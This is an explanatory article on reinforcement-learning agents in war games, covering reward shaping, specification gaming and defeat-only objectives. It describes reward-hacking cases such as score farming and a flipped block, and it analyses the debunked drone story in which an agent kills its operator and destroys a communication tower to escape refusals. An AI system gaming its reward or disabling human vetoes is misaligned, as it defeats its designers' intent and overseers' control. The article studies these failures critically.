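# When neural networks trained to win war games went wrong: cheating, extreme tactics and objectives that count only victory

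## How a neural network learns to win a war game

A war game is a simulated contest in which players fight for territory, units or survival. The term covers board games such as Diplomacy, commercial computer games such as *StarCraft II*, and combat simulators that armed forces use to test plans and equipment. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to play such games, in several cases well enough to challenge the best humans. Some of these networks collected points without finishing the fight, won through faults in the game's program, or settled on tactics that no human commander would accept.

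*AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British Ministry of Defence, lists the ministry's goals, which include finding tactics that would get better results from existing equipment. Of the games that AI researchers commonly use, Goodman, Risi and Lucas judge *StarCraft II* and the team game *Dota 2* to be among the closest to military war games. They note, however, that these two commercial games end in a win or a loss, whereas a military game may also count casualties and cost.

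### One small battle

Suppose five Blue riflemen fight six Red ones on a small field. Every soldier starts with 40 points of health and dies at zero. A hand-written script controls Red, and a neural network controls Blue. The rules follow those of the skirmishes in SMAC, a shared test for learning methods built inside *StarCraft II*. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test.

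At each step the network receives a list of numbers for each Blue soldier. The list covers only what lies within that soldier's sight range: the distance and direction of each visible friend and enemy, their remaining health, the last actions of visible friends, and a few points of terrain. War gamers call this restriction the fog of war. In SMAC, the list does not distinguish a dead comrade from one beyond sight range.

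The soldier can then move in one of four directions, stand still, or fire at one of the six enemies if that enemy is in range. That makes eleven possible actions, so five soldiers acting at once have $11^5$, or 161,051, possible combinations at every step. The battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out.

An *agent* is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. In SMAC, each soldier is a separate agent. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. Here the policy is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable constants called weights. The network takes in the observation as numbers and outputs a preference for each of the eleven actions, for instance as a probability.

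Training also needs a number to increase, called the *reward*, which the program adds up over a game. SMAC offers a simple one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An objective that depends only on whether the agent beats its adversary is a defeat-only objective.

SMAC counts a game that runs out of time as a defeat. If a timeout scored zero instead, with a win worth 1 and a defeat worth −1, a side with win probability $p$ would expect $2p - 1$ from fighting and zero from running away until time ran out. Running away would then be the better policy whenever $p$ was below one half.

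### What thousands of games change

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely. At the start the weights are random, so each Blue soldier picks more or less blindly, with a probability of about 9% for each action. The training program plays a batch of games this way and records every observation, action and reward. Then it adjusts the weights. In one common family of methods the adjustment after each recorded action is

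$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

$\theta$ is the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability the policy gave action $a$ after observation $o$. $R$ is the total reward that followed, $b$ is the average total in similar games, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps each step short. Every action in a game that went better than average becomes slightly more probable in similar situations, and every action in a game that went worse becomes slightly less probable.

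This way of assigning credit is crude, because a good shot in a lost battle becomes less probable along with the blunders around it, but over thousands of games the errors in credit mostly average out. For example, a rifleman might have two enemies in range, one with 40 points of health left and one with 8. Firing at the weaker enemy soon removes a gun from Red's side, so games that contain this choice end in victory a little more often, and its probability gradually rises from 9% towards 100%. The network learns this without a programmed rule about weakened enemies. Human players call the technique focus fire, and Samvelyan and colleagues list it among the skills that SMAC battles demand, along with *kiting*, which means retreating just fast enough that the pursuing enemy does little or no damage.

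Another method, Q-learning, trains the network to predict the total reward that each action will bring, and the agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. Both methods evaluate a way of playing only by its reward. If a strange or ugly action raises $R$, training makes it more likely, as it would any other action.

### Why designers pay for more than victory

The formula also shows why agents can learn nothing from a defeat-only objective. Five soldiers acting at random against six competent ones may lose every one of the first ten thousand games. Then $R$ is always −1, so the average $b$ is also −1 and the adjustment is zero. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a learning method on SMAC, calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most of its battles. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) deliberately keeps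 this difficulty, rewarding the agents only when every enemy is dead, because it studies how agents can explore when rewards are rare.

The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, which gives extra points for intermediate steps. By default, SMAC rewards damage dealt, each enemy killed and winning. *Shapley Machine* (2025) lists the points as the damage itself, 10 per enemy killed and 200 for victory, with the total then scaled so that the maximum is 20. In the imaginary battle, a perfect game earns 240 points for damage, 60 for kills and 200 for the win, or 500 before scaling. A Blue side that kills five Red soldiers before being wiped out earns 250, half the maximum. Under the plain reward it would receive −1 for losing, the same as a side that never fired a shot.

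Shaping gives this partial credit so that training can distinguish a narrow loss from a rout. But training then optimizes a different number from the one the designers care about. Samvelyan and colleagues state that the goal in SMAC is to maximize the share of battles won, but they recommend the shaped reward as the standard setting in the same paper.

How much harm the substitution does depends on the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes an example from outside war games. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return to the surface. This happens so rarely that a reward for it alone gives no usable signal, so designers commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises with every monster killed. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed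 near the entrance and killed monsters there, without progressing towards the amulet. In war games, Goodman and colleagues point out, a commander may have to accept casualties now to take a position that decides the battle later, and a reward that penalises each casualty discourages this.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions in passing that adding rewards through shaping doesn't change which policy is best if the shaping is *potential-based*. The designer assigns every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and rewards the agent with the change, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, whenever the game moves from $s$ to $s'$. (If later rewards are discounted, $\Phi(s')$ is multiplied by the discount factor.) For example, the potential could be minus the total health of Red's soldiers, and zero once the game is over. Blue then gains 10 points for ten points of damage and loses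 them if a Red soldier heals by ten. Over a complete game, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, which is always 240 points, so policies differ in total reward only by whether they win or lose. SMAC's bonuses and most game scores are not potential-based.

### Playing against copies

Red's script never improves, so a policy that has learned to beat it can learn nothing more from it, and may have learned little except how to beat that script. *Self-play* replaces the script with copies or earlier versions of the agent, so the opponent gets stronger as the agent does. It also eases the problem of rare victories, because when two equal copies fight to a finish, one of them wins. Training therefore includes both wins and losses from the start, provided that untrained agents can finish the game.

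The results can go well beyond human practice. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the board game Go, said in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that over 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered the corner patterns that human players had refined over many centuries. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

Self-play best suits a *zero-sum game*, such as a duel scored +1 and −1, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. No outcome is good for both sides, so neither can gain from restraint that also benefits its opponent. In a *general-sum game*, all the players can gain or lose together. Suppose Blue and Red can also agree to a ceasefire that scores +0.5 for each, and that mutual destruction scores −1 for each. Each side now has to consider whether it can trust the other, and a policy that does well against one partner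 may do badly against another. Samvelyan and colleagues cite this dependence on the choice of opponents as one reason general-sum games are harder to use as tests.

Reward shaping can unintentionally make a zero-sum game non-zero-sum. If both copies of the network in self-play earn points for the damage they deal, a long exchange of fire raises both rewards, so they no longer sum to zero even though only one side can win the battle. Designers can make the game zero-sum again by subtracting from each side's reward whatever the other side earns.

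### Three things that can differ

The designers of the imaginary battle want Blue to win as capable soldiers might, with tolerable losses and by means that would work on a real field. The reward they use to train the agent counts something narrower, such as dead enemies, and the simulator permits anything its code allows, whether or not it is realistic. In the war-game cases, a failure is a gap between what the designers want and either what the reward counts or what the simulator permits.

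Two hypothetical cases illustrate the gaps. If the reward is +1 for any victory, a policy that sacrifices four soldiers as bait and wins with the fifth scores the same as one that brings all five home, even if the designers cared about the difference. In the second case, a bug lets a soldier stand partly inside a wall, where he can shoot but cannot be hit. A victory won this way is worthless as a lesson in tactics, even if the reward is exactly what the designers meant.

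*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) applies this distinction in a set of small test environments. Besides the reward the agent receives, there is a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. The designers can write such a function because the environments are simple enough for them to specify everything they want. In a war game they usually can't, and they find out what they left out by watching the agent play.

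Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when an agent gains high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. They attribute such behaviour to the task specification, in which they include the training environment as well as the reward, rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

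Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking along the same two gaps, into flawed rewards and flawed environments, and admit that the border is fuzzy. In the case of the soldier in the wall, for example, engineers could repair the wall or deduct points from anyone who stands there, and their choice would determine whether the case counts as a flawed environment or a flawed reward.

It is harder to decide which surprises count as failures. The move that made AlphaGo famous in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to professionals but helped to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and say that no objective test separates the two ends. Whether a surprising tactic in a war game counts as a failure therefore depends a good deal on the judgement of the person describing it.

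### Where the cases come from

Most of the known cases reached a wider public through three collections. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a master list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. She merged several lists kept by others, put the entries in a common format, and added a form for anyone to submit more. The list began with 30 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 two years later. She includes cases where the agent clearly games its objective and leaves out solutions that are merely surprising or poor.

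*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, also appeared in 2018 and collects anecdotes from a neighbouring field. Digital evolution keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each with a *fitness function*, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. The fitness function plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning and has the same weaknesses. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people vouching for the stories are largely those who ran the experiments.

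The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the search to the rest of machine learning. Dharna and colleagues asked for anecdotes on social media and through their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had told them such stories before. Of the paper's 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The paper mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

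All three collections are deliberate selections of striking stories, so they can't show how often such failures happen. How far to trust any single story is a separate question. Even a case that appears in all three may rest on one person's account, because Krakovna's list drew on Lehman's material, and Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all helped edit the 2026 collection. The 2026 collection adds the most direct testimony about war games, since two of its new anecdotes are about SMAC and each comes from one of the researchers who built it.

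## Which of the reported failures happened

Three of the best-known stories about combat programs going wrong concern spaceships that invented super-weapons, a military drone that killed its operator, and game characters that made peace after four years of war. None of them is a case of a neural network learning something its designers did not want.

In a *learned failure*, training makes an agent more likely to do something its designers did not want, because that behaviour raises the reward. A failure counts as learned only if someone trained a system, the system behaved this way in an actual run, and the behaviour earned more reward than the alternatives tried during training. An ordinary programming bug can produce equally odd behaviour without any training. In a thought experiment, the reward may well favour the behaviour, but nobody has run it, and a joke need not involve a run or a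 reward at all.

A bug can be part of a learned failure. The soldier can shoot from inside a wall only because of a fault in the simulator, but he goes there because training made that move more likely. If the fault had put soldiers in walls at random throughout training, the result would have been a bug but not a learned failure.

### The super-weapons of *Elite Dangerous*

*Elite Dangerous* is an online space game by the British studio Frontier Developments in which players fight one another and computer-controlled ships. After an update in 2016, some of the computer-controlled ships began to fire weapons that did not exist in the game, such as a railgun that fired as fast as a pulse laser instead of at its usual slow rate. The same update had made these ships better at combat and let them pull players out of high-speed travel, so players had trouble escaping.

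Zac Antonaci, who managed Frontier's player community, blamed a networking issue that had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". (NPCs are non-player characters, which the computer controls.) He was right about the cause, but his wording implied that the AI had done the merging, and much of the press took it that way. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* quoted him but still reported that the AI "was building entirely new WMDs". Kotaku UK's headline was *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016), a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. MCV's *Developers didn’t expect NPCs to create super weapons* repeated the claim, citing Kotaku. Antonaci himself had joked that Frontier did not suspect an uprising, in a passage reprinted in PCGamesN's *Elite fights back against AI's "Skynet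 style uprising"*.

Mark Allen, the programmer who fixed the fault, explained it in a thread on Frontier's forum, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon has a pointer, a stored memory address, that leads to a block of 40 to 50 values setting its range, rate of fire and so on. Before the update, the pointer always led to fixed data that came with the game. The update let players and NPCs modify their weapons, so Allen changed the code to let the pointer also lead to a block assembled from a basic weapon and its modifications.

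In a shared game, one player's machine runs each NPC and hands it over to another machine when needed. During some handovers, the pointer ended up at another weapon's block. A stray pointer usually leads to nonsense, which makes a program crash or fail a check, but this one always led to valid weapon data, so none of the checks caught it. In Allen's example, a railgun read the data of a weapon that fires twelve pellets at once. It therefore requested twelve shots, but the code that produced the shots still treated it as a railgun and fired twelve railgun rounds. Players' own weapons never did this because a player's ship never changes machines.

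Nothing in this account involves training or a reward. The fault also looks more like a bug than something a program learned. According to Allen, it could mix almost any two weapons, and in most cases the extra shots appeared on screen but did no damage. A program learning to win would have had no reason to keep the harmless versions. A volunteer moderator in the forum thread pointed out that people playing alone should never see the bug, since there is no second machine to take over an NPC, and one player there who had always played alone reported that he hadn't seen it.

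The correction spread less widely than the story. Massively OP, a site about online games, explained that the weapons had fetched the wrong data. But *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes the super-weapons among cases of real learning programs that gamed their objectives. A commenter there eventually found Allen's post and concluded that learning was not involved. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* says that algorithms "exploited flaws in the rules" of the game to invent weapons, which describes a learned failure rather than the bug that Allen fixed.

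### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's conference on air and space combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up the conference for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. On 1 June, Willison (2023) copied out their passage on Hamilton's talk, before the society amended it.

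In that passage, Hamilton describes a "simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred. The operator's refusals got in the way, so the drone attacked the operator. TheBlaze quotes Hamilton's account of the attempted fix: "We trained the system", he said, by taking away points for killing the operator. The drone instead destroyed the communication tower so that the refusals could no longer reach it.

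The story spread widely within days. On 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton said he had misspoken. According to the note, which PolitiFact quotes, the "rogue AI drone simulation" was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) and Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) both reported that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said the service had run no such simulation.

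The Air Force has an interest in denying the story, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* notes that outsiders cannot verify which simulations the Air Force has run. Stefanek's suggestion that the remarks were taken out of context is also hard to reconcile with Hamilton's words, "We trained the system". Hamilton's explanation that he misspoke fits better. Still, the claim that this experiment took place came from Hamilton, and he has withdrawn it. That leaves no evidence of such a simulation, although the denials don't prove that none exists.

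The reasoning in the thought experiment holds under its assumptions, which is probably why so many people believed it. Suppose there are 20 missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on six of them. An obedient drone earns 140 points. If the drone may fire unless it hears a refusal, it can earn 200 by killing the operator first. A penalty of 100 points for killing the operator cuts that to 100, so obeying scores higher again. But the drone can still earn 200 by destroying the tower instead, which carries no penalty.

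The result depends on whether the designers let the drone attack when the operator sends no answer. If it needs an explicit yes for each attack, as real weapons procedures might well require, destroying the tower earns nothing. The simulator must also include the operator and the tower as objects that the drone can destroy, and the drone must attack them by chance often enough during training for the extra points to affect what it learns. No experiment tested whether these conditions held in a realistic set-up. Hamilton may be right that the outcome is plausible, but his story is an argument about a reward, not an observation of a trained system.

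### The peace of the *Quake III* bots

*Quake III Arena* (1999) is a shooting game in which computer-controlled players, called bots, can take the place of people. In 2011 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan claimed that he had set 16 bots fighting on a server in 2007 and forgotten about them. He wrote that when he returned four years later, they were all standing still, and that they turned to watch him as he walked around. When he fired a shot, he said, they ran for the nearest weapons and killed him, and the server crashed. He also claimed that each bot had built up a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics.

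The press picked this up in July 2013. PCR's *Game’s bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013) attributed the story to the 4chan thread, and HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* warned that it might be a hoax. HuffPost UK later added an update saying it had received a tip that the original post was a joke. The tipster is unnamed, so the tip alone is weak evidence against the story. The way the bots work is much stronger evidence.

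J.M.P. van Waveren, who wrote the Quake III Arena bots, described them in his Delft thesis, *The Quake III Arena Bot* (2001). According to the thesis, the bots do not use neural networks. They choose weapons and items by looking up numbers in text files. For example, a bot with an enemy in range rates the lightning gun at 70 if it has 50 units of ammunition and at 80 if it has 200, and it uses whichever weapon rates highest. Van Waveren states that the characters do not change during play, so a bot has the same style and skill every time. He also required all the bots in a game to fit into a few megabytes of memory together, whereas the 4chan files would have come to 8 gigabytes.

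The game did contain one way for bots to change. Van Waveren describes a tool for tuning the bots' numbers. Perhaps ten bots fight duels, and the program ranks them. It then picks two bots, usually high-ranking ones, averages their numbers, makes small random changes and gives the result to a low-ranking bot. Debian's *ai_main.c*, a file from the game's published source code, shows that this "interbreeding" is a separate mode with its own settings that somebody has to switch on. It changes the priority a bot gives each item, such as armour or a health pack, but not whether the bot shoots at an enemy in view.

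Peace would also have been a losing strategy. A player in the ordinary free-for-all game scores a point for each kill and loses one for suicide, but loses nothing when killed by someone else. Survival earns no points, although the 4chan user supposed that the bots had learned to stand still to survive. If the tuning tool ranked bots by duels won, as van Waveren suggests, it would soon have overwritten the numbers of any bot that never fired.

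Crookes (2013), in *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world*, asked Graeme Devine, a designer of the game, whether bots might end up standing around. Devine said they might, but probably because of rounding errors: "they may be blind". The bots' clock counts seconds in a number format that keeps only about seven significant digits, so it loses precision as the count grows. After four years without a restart, the clock would stand at about 126 million seconds and could advance only in steps of eight seconds. So even if someone did find 16 motionless bots, rounding errors in the clock would explain it better than a truce.

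Researchers have since trained real learning agents in the same game, and those agents fight. Gerrits used evolutionary methods to train neural networks for teams of bots in *Quake III*'s capture-the-flag mode, and reports that these bots did better than the built-in ones. According to PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag*, DeepMind trained agents on about 450,000 games of a simplified version of that mode, and they learned to beat human teams.

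### Grades of evidence

The best support for a reported failure is a published experiment, which describes the reward and the simulator well enough for someone else to repeat the training. The LessWrong list has a good example from outside war games. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

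A first-hand account by someone who ran the system ranks below this, such as the two stories about StarCraft battles that researchers contributed to the 2026 collection. Such a witness knows what the reward was and whether the behaviour grew during training. But memory is unreliable, and the witness's explanation of why the agent behaved as it did may be an untested guess. Allen's post is also a first-hand account, but it deserves more trust than most because he had to understand the cause to repair it, and because other people could check what followed from his explanation.

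A second-hand report is weaker evidence, especially if nobody can trace it to its source. The LessWrong list includes a football-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. David Andre and Astro Teller, who trained the robot, told this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the story can be traced directly to the people involved. Commenters on the same list discuss an old story about a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had only learned to recognise cloudy weather. One of them traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whose version involves differently developed rolls of film instead of clouds. Something like it may well have happened, but it is not clear to whom.

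The lowest grade is for claims that better evidence has refuted or that their own source has withdrawn. It should apply only to those claims, not to the whole story. The strange weapons in *Elite Dangerous* were real, and Frontier had to patch the game, but the claim that an AI invented them has been refuted. Hamilton withdrew his claim that a simulation took place, but not his claim that a badly chosen reward could lead to the behavior he described.

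At least five outlets and lists presented the super-weapons as the AI's own work. Several of them relied on the same statement by Antonaci or on each other, so the repetition does not raise the story's grade.

### Why a collection can't give a rate

Even with better evidence for each story, we couldn't calculate a failure rate from a collection of them, because nobody counted the training runs, including those without a surprise. The roughly 60 examples on Krakovna's list would mean a rate of one in a hundred if they came from 6,000 runs, or one in a hundred thousand if they came from six million.

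It is unclear whether the collections overstate or understate how common failures are. They may overstate it, because people pass on the striking cases and forget the thousands of dull runs. But they also miss many failures. An engineer who finds a soldier shooting from inside a wall will usually fix the wall and restart the training, and may never mention it outside the team.

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen with a given kind of reward, which is useful for a designer to know before using that reward. Reported cases are a much less reliable guide to which kinds of failure are most common. If a collection holds ten agents that cheated and two that refused to fight, cheating may be more common, or people may report it more often because it makes a better story. To find out, researchers would have to choose a set of training runs in advance, inspect every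 one for unwanted behaviour and publish all the results, including the uninteresting ones. Even then, the rate would apply only to the games and rewards they had chosen.

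## What an objective of defeating the adversary leaves out

Collected stories can't show how often combat agents go wrong, but a defeat-only objective is simple enough that anyone can work out on paper what it ignores. With +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, a policy $\pi$ that wins with probability $p$ in a game without draws has the expected reward

$$V(\pi) = 2p - 1$$

Only the probability of winning appears in the formula, so the number of soldiers who survive makes no difference.

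In the board game Go, players count points at the end, and a lead of half a point wins as surely as a lead of fifty. *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf's commentary on the one game that AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, explains that the program optimised its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. Such programs often give away points late in a game that they are certain to win. Wasting the points doesn't help them, but it doesn't reduce their reward either.

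### Eighty units for one percentage point

In a war game, an objective that counts only victory ignores how many of its own units a side loses. Suppose a side with 100 units has two plans. Plan A wins 90% of its games and loses 10 units in each, while plan B wins 91% and loses 90 units in each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, plan A averages $2 \times 0.90 - 1 = 0.80$ and plan B averages $2 \times 0.91 - 1 = 0.82$, so training pushes the policy towards plan B. Over a hundred games, plan B wins one more game than plan A and loses 8,000 more units.

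Now subtract $c$ from a plan's value for each unit lost. Plan A is then worth $0.80 - 10c$ and plan B $0.82 - 90c$. Plan A is better when $80c$ is greater than 0.02, that is, when $c$ is above 0.00025.

| | Games won | Units lost | Value if units cost nothing | Value if each lost unit costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Plan B | 91% | 90 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The price that reverses the choice is very low. At 0.00025 per unit, losing the whole army costs 0.025, while the difference between winning and losing is 2. Designers who value the army at more than one-eightieth of that difference should therefore choose plan A. (A price can also be too high. Above 0.18 per unit, surrendering at once with no losses, which scores −1, beats plan A.)

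Whether a real training run would settle on plan B depends on how many games it plays. Win rates fluctuate by chance, and it takes roughly 7,000 games with each plan to clearly detect a gap of one percentage point. A small run might end up with either plan by luck. Large runs play far more games than that, so they can settle on a plan for an advantage that a human commander would never notice, no matter how many units the plan loses.

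*Reward misspecification* is the general term for this mismatch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses it whenever the training reward fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outcomes. If the designers' true objective subtracts 0.001 for each lost unit, plan A ranks first under that objective, but plan B ranks first under the defeat-only reward. Skalse and colleagues proposed a related test in 2022. As restated in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a stand-in for the true reward is *unhackable* only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Moving from plan A to plan B raises the defeat-only reward by 0.02 but lowers the true reward by 0.06, so the defeat-only reward fails the test for these designers.

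### The argument in four premises

The example assumes that a plan like B exists and that training finds it. The general argument that a defeat-only objective leads to trouble has to support both assumptions:

1. Training raises whatever the reward counts and is indifferent to the rest.
2. A reward for defeating the adversary leaves out the agent's own losses, harm to bystanders, unwritten rules and what follows the war.
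3. In a rich enough game, some route to victory sacrifices one or more of these.
4. The stronger the search for ways to win, the more often it finds such a route.

If all four hold, an agent with a defeat-only objective will sooner or later win in a way that its designers reject.

The indifference in premise 1 follows almost directly from the update rule, in which the total reward is the only information about how well a game went. Indifference alone might do little harm, since it gives an agent no reason to waste its units, but it becomes dangerous when resources are scarce. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of a world with limited resources, and an AI system whose objective mentions only some of those features. The paper derives conditions under which optimising the incomplete objective indefinitely drives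 the person's overall benefit arbitrarily low. In a war game, units, time and ground are all limited, and a side can often use up more of them to gain a slightly better chance of winning.

When the objective is only to defeat the adversary, a win earns the full reward even if a village burned beside the battlefield or the agent attacked under a flag of truce. The objective also leaves out the aftermath, which is easier to overlook because the game stops at the moment of victory. An agent that fires its last shell to win loses no reward, although a real army may face another enemy the next morning.

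Whether premise 3 holds depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a player has nothing to sacrifice. In a game with hundreds of units and hours of play, only some of the possible plans are acceptable, so the best plan overall must win at least as often as the best acceptable plan. It may not win more often, because the most reliable way to win is sometimes also the one with the fewest casualties, for example when the final assault requires surviving units.

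This matters for premise 4, which is less obvious than it seems. Suppose a tenth of all plans are unacceptable, and a search tries many plans and keeps the one that wins most often. If acceptability is unrelated to winning, the chosen plan has a one in ten chance of being unacceptable, whether the search tried a hundred plans or a million. Stronger search makes a rejected victory more likely only if sacrifices tend to help win, so that unacceptable plans are more common among the best plans than among plans overall.

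There is some evidence that, once a reward is flawed, more capable agents often do worse on the true objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger networks scored higher on the reward used in training and lower on the true reward. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell. When agents could choose their actions more precisely, the training reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Some of the declines were sudden, so a test of a slightly weaker agent might have given no warning. These experiments show what extra capability can do when the training reward already differs from the true one, but not how often rewarding only the adversary's defeat creates such a difference.

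Following Manheim (2019), *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, we can expect trouble among the best plans because heavy optimisation can push a system into situations where the factors its simplified model omits matter most, even if the model works well in ordinary situations. Manheim argues that several interacting agents make this worse, because each must also predict the others from an imperfect model of them. He considers self-play especially likely to reinforce a system's own mistakes.

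The words "sooner or later" make the conclusion a claim about many projects. If each of twenty independent projects had a 5% chance of producing a victory that its designers reject, the chance of at least one would be 64%. But the premises don't establish whether the chance for each project is 5% or 0.05%.

### When victory is all that the designers want

In a pure game, premise 2 is false. A chess player who gives up the queen to force checkmate has lost nothing of value, because the pieces don't matter once the game is over. A Go program that wins by only half a point has lost nothing either. If the designers want only victory, an objective of defeating the adversary leaves nothing out, and an ugly winning tactic is a discovery rather than a failure.

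This objection is right, and it limits the argument to games that represent something outside the game. A *StarCraft II* player has no reason to care about the marines lost in plan B, but an officer who uses the same simulation to plan an operation does, even though the game, the reward and the trained network are identical. Whether an objective that counts only victory is incomplete therefore depends on what people intend to do with the result, and nobody can tell that by inspecting the program alone.

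Pure games do have a few unwritten rules. The designers of a chess program would presumably reject a win gained by crashing the opponent's computer. One could argue that this isn't a win at chess at all. If so, the fault is in how the program detects victory, not in the decision to reward it.

Many combat simulators contain no civilians, so an agent trained in one can't learn to sacrifice them. Its plan may still kill civilians if someone carries it out in the real world. Adding a penalty for civilian deaths to the reward would not help, because the simulator would have none to count. This omission is therefore a reason to worry about war games in general more than about defeat-only objectives.

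Designers can watch the winning plan and reject it if they dislike it. A defence ministry looking for unfamiliar tactics may even want to see extreme ones, if only to know what an enemy with fewer scruples could do. An objective that counts only victory becomes dangerous when people adopt a plan because it won, without checking how, or when the agent acts faster than anyone can check.

### Agents that fought over apples

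One of the best-known experiments on aggression between learning agents rewarded them for collecting apples, not for defeating each other. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) placed two agents on a small grid with a patch of apples. An agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a set number of steps. Each agent could also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. A hit earned no points and took none directly from the victim, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself.

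Each agent had its own small neural network, learned by Q-learning, and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

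The researchers then paired peaceful and aggressive policies and recorded how many apples each collected. In most of the settings where private and common interest conflicted, the results formed a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the paper's standard version, two peaceful players get 3 each and two aggressive players get 1 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores higher by being aggressive, whatever the other does, although both score higher if both are peaceful than if both are aggressive. On the apple field, two aggressive agents usually took turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got any.

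Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, objected that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. He argued that an agent in a game that allows shooting will shoot when it helps, and that nobody should expect it to invent a moral rule against doing so. He advised against giving AI systems guns.

Loukides is right that the shooting itself should surprise nobody. But the agents had the same beam in every setting, so its presence can't explain why they used it more in some settings than in others. Leibo and colleagues measured which conditions made attacks worth learning. Loukides came close to this idea when he guessed that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy.

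In *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, Payne interpreted the same results from the perspective of strategy. He argued that the agents fought for individual gain, whereas human cooperation grew out of conflict between groups, and that an AI system's inclination to cooperate or compete may therefore differ radically from ours. He called the agents' decisions "rational" in the game-theory sense. Leibo and colleagues were more cautious and compared the agents' behaviour to habit rather than conscious deliberation.

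The apple game is a hard case for the idea of a defeat-only objective because its agents attacked each other, although nobody had told them to defeat each other. It is a general-sum game, in which both agents can do well by leaving each other alone. But its reward had the same indifference as a defeat-only objective (premise 1), since it counted an agent's own apples and left out what happened to the other agent. So replacing "defeat the enemy" with a peaceful-sounding goal does not remove the incentive to attack if attacking helps to reach that goal.

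However, Leibo and colleagues built the game to find out when conflict would emerge, and they did, so it isn't a failure in the sense of designers getting something other than what they wanted. Researchers still use games of this type to study when conflict emerges, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of them that runs much faster than earlier versions.

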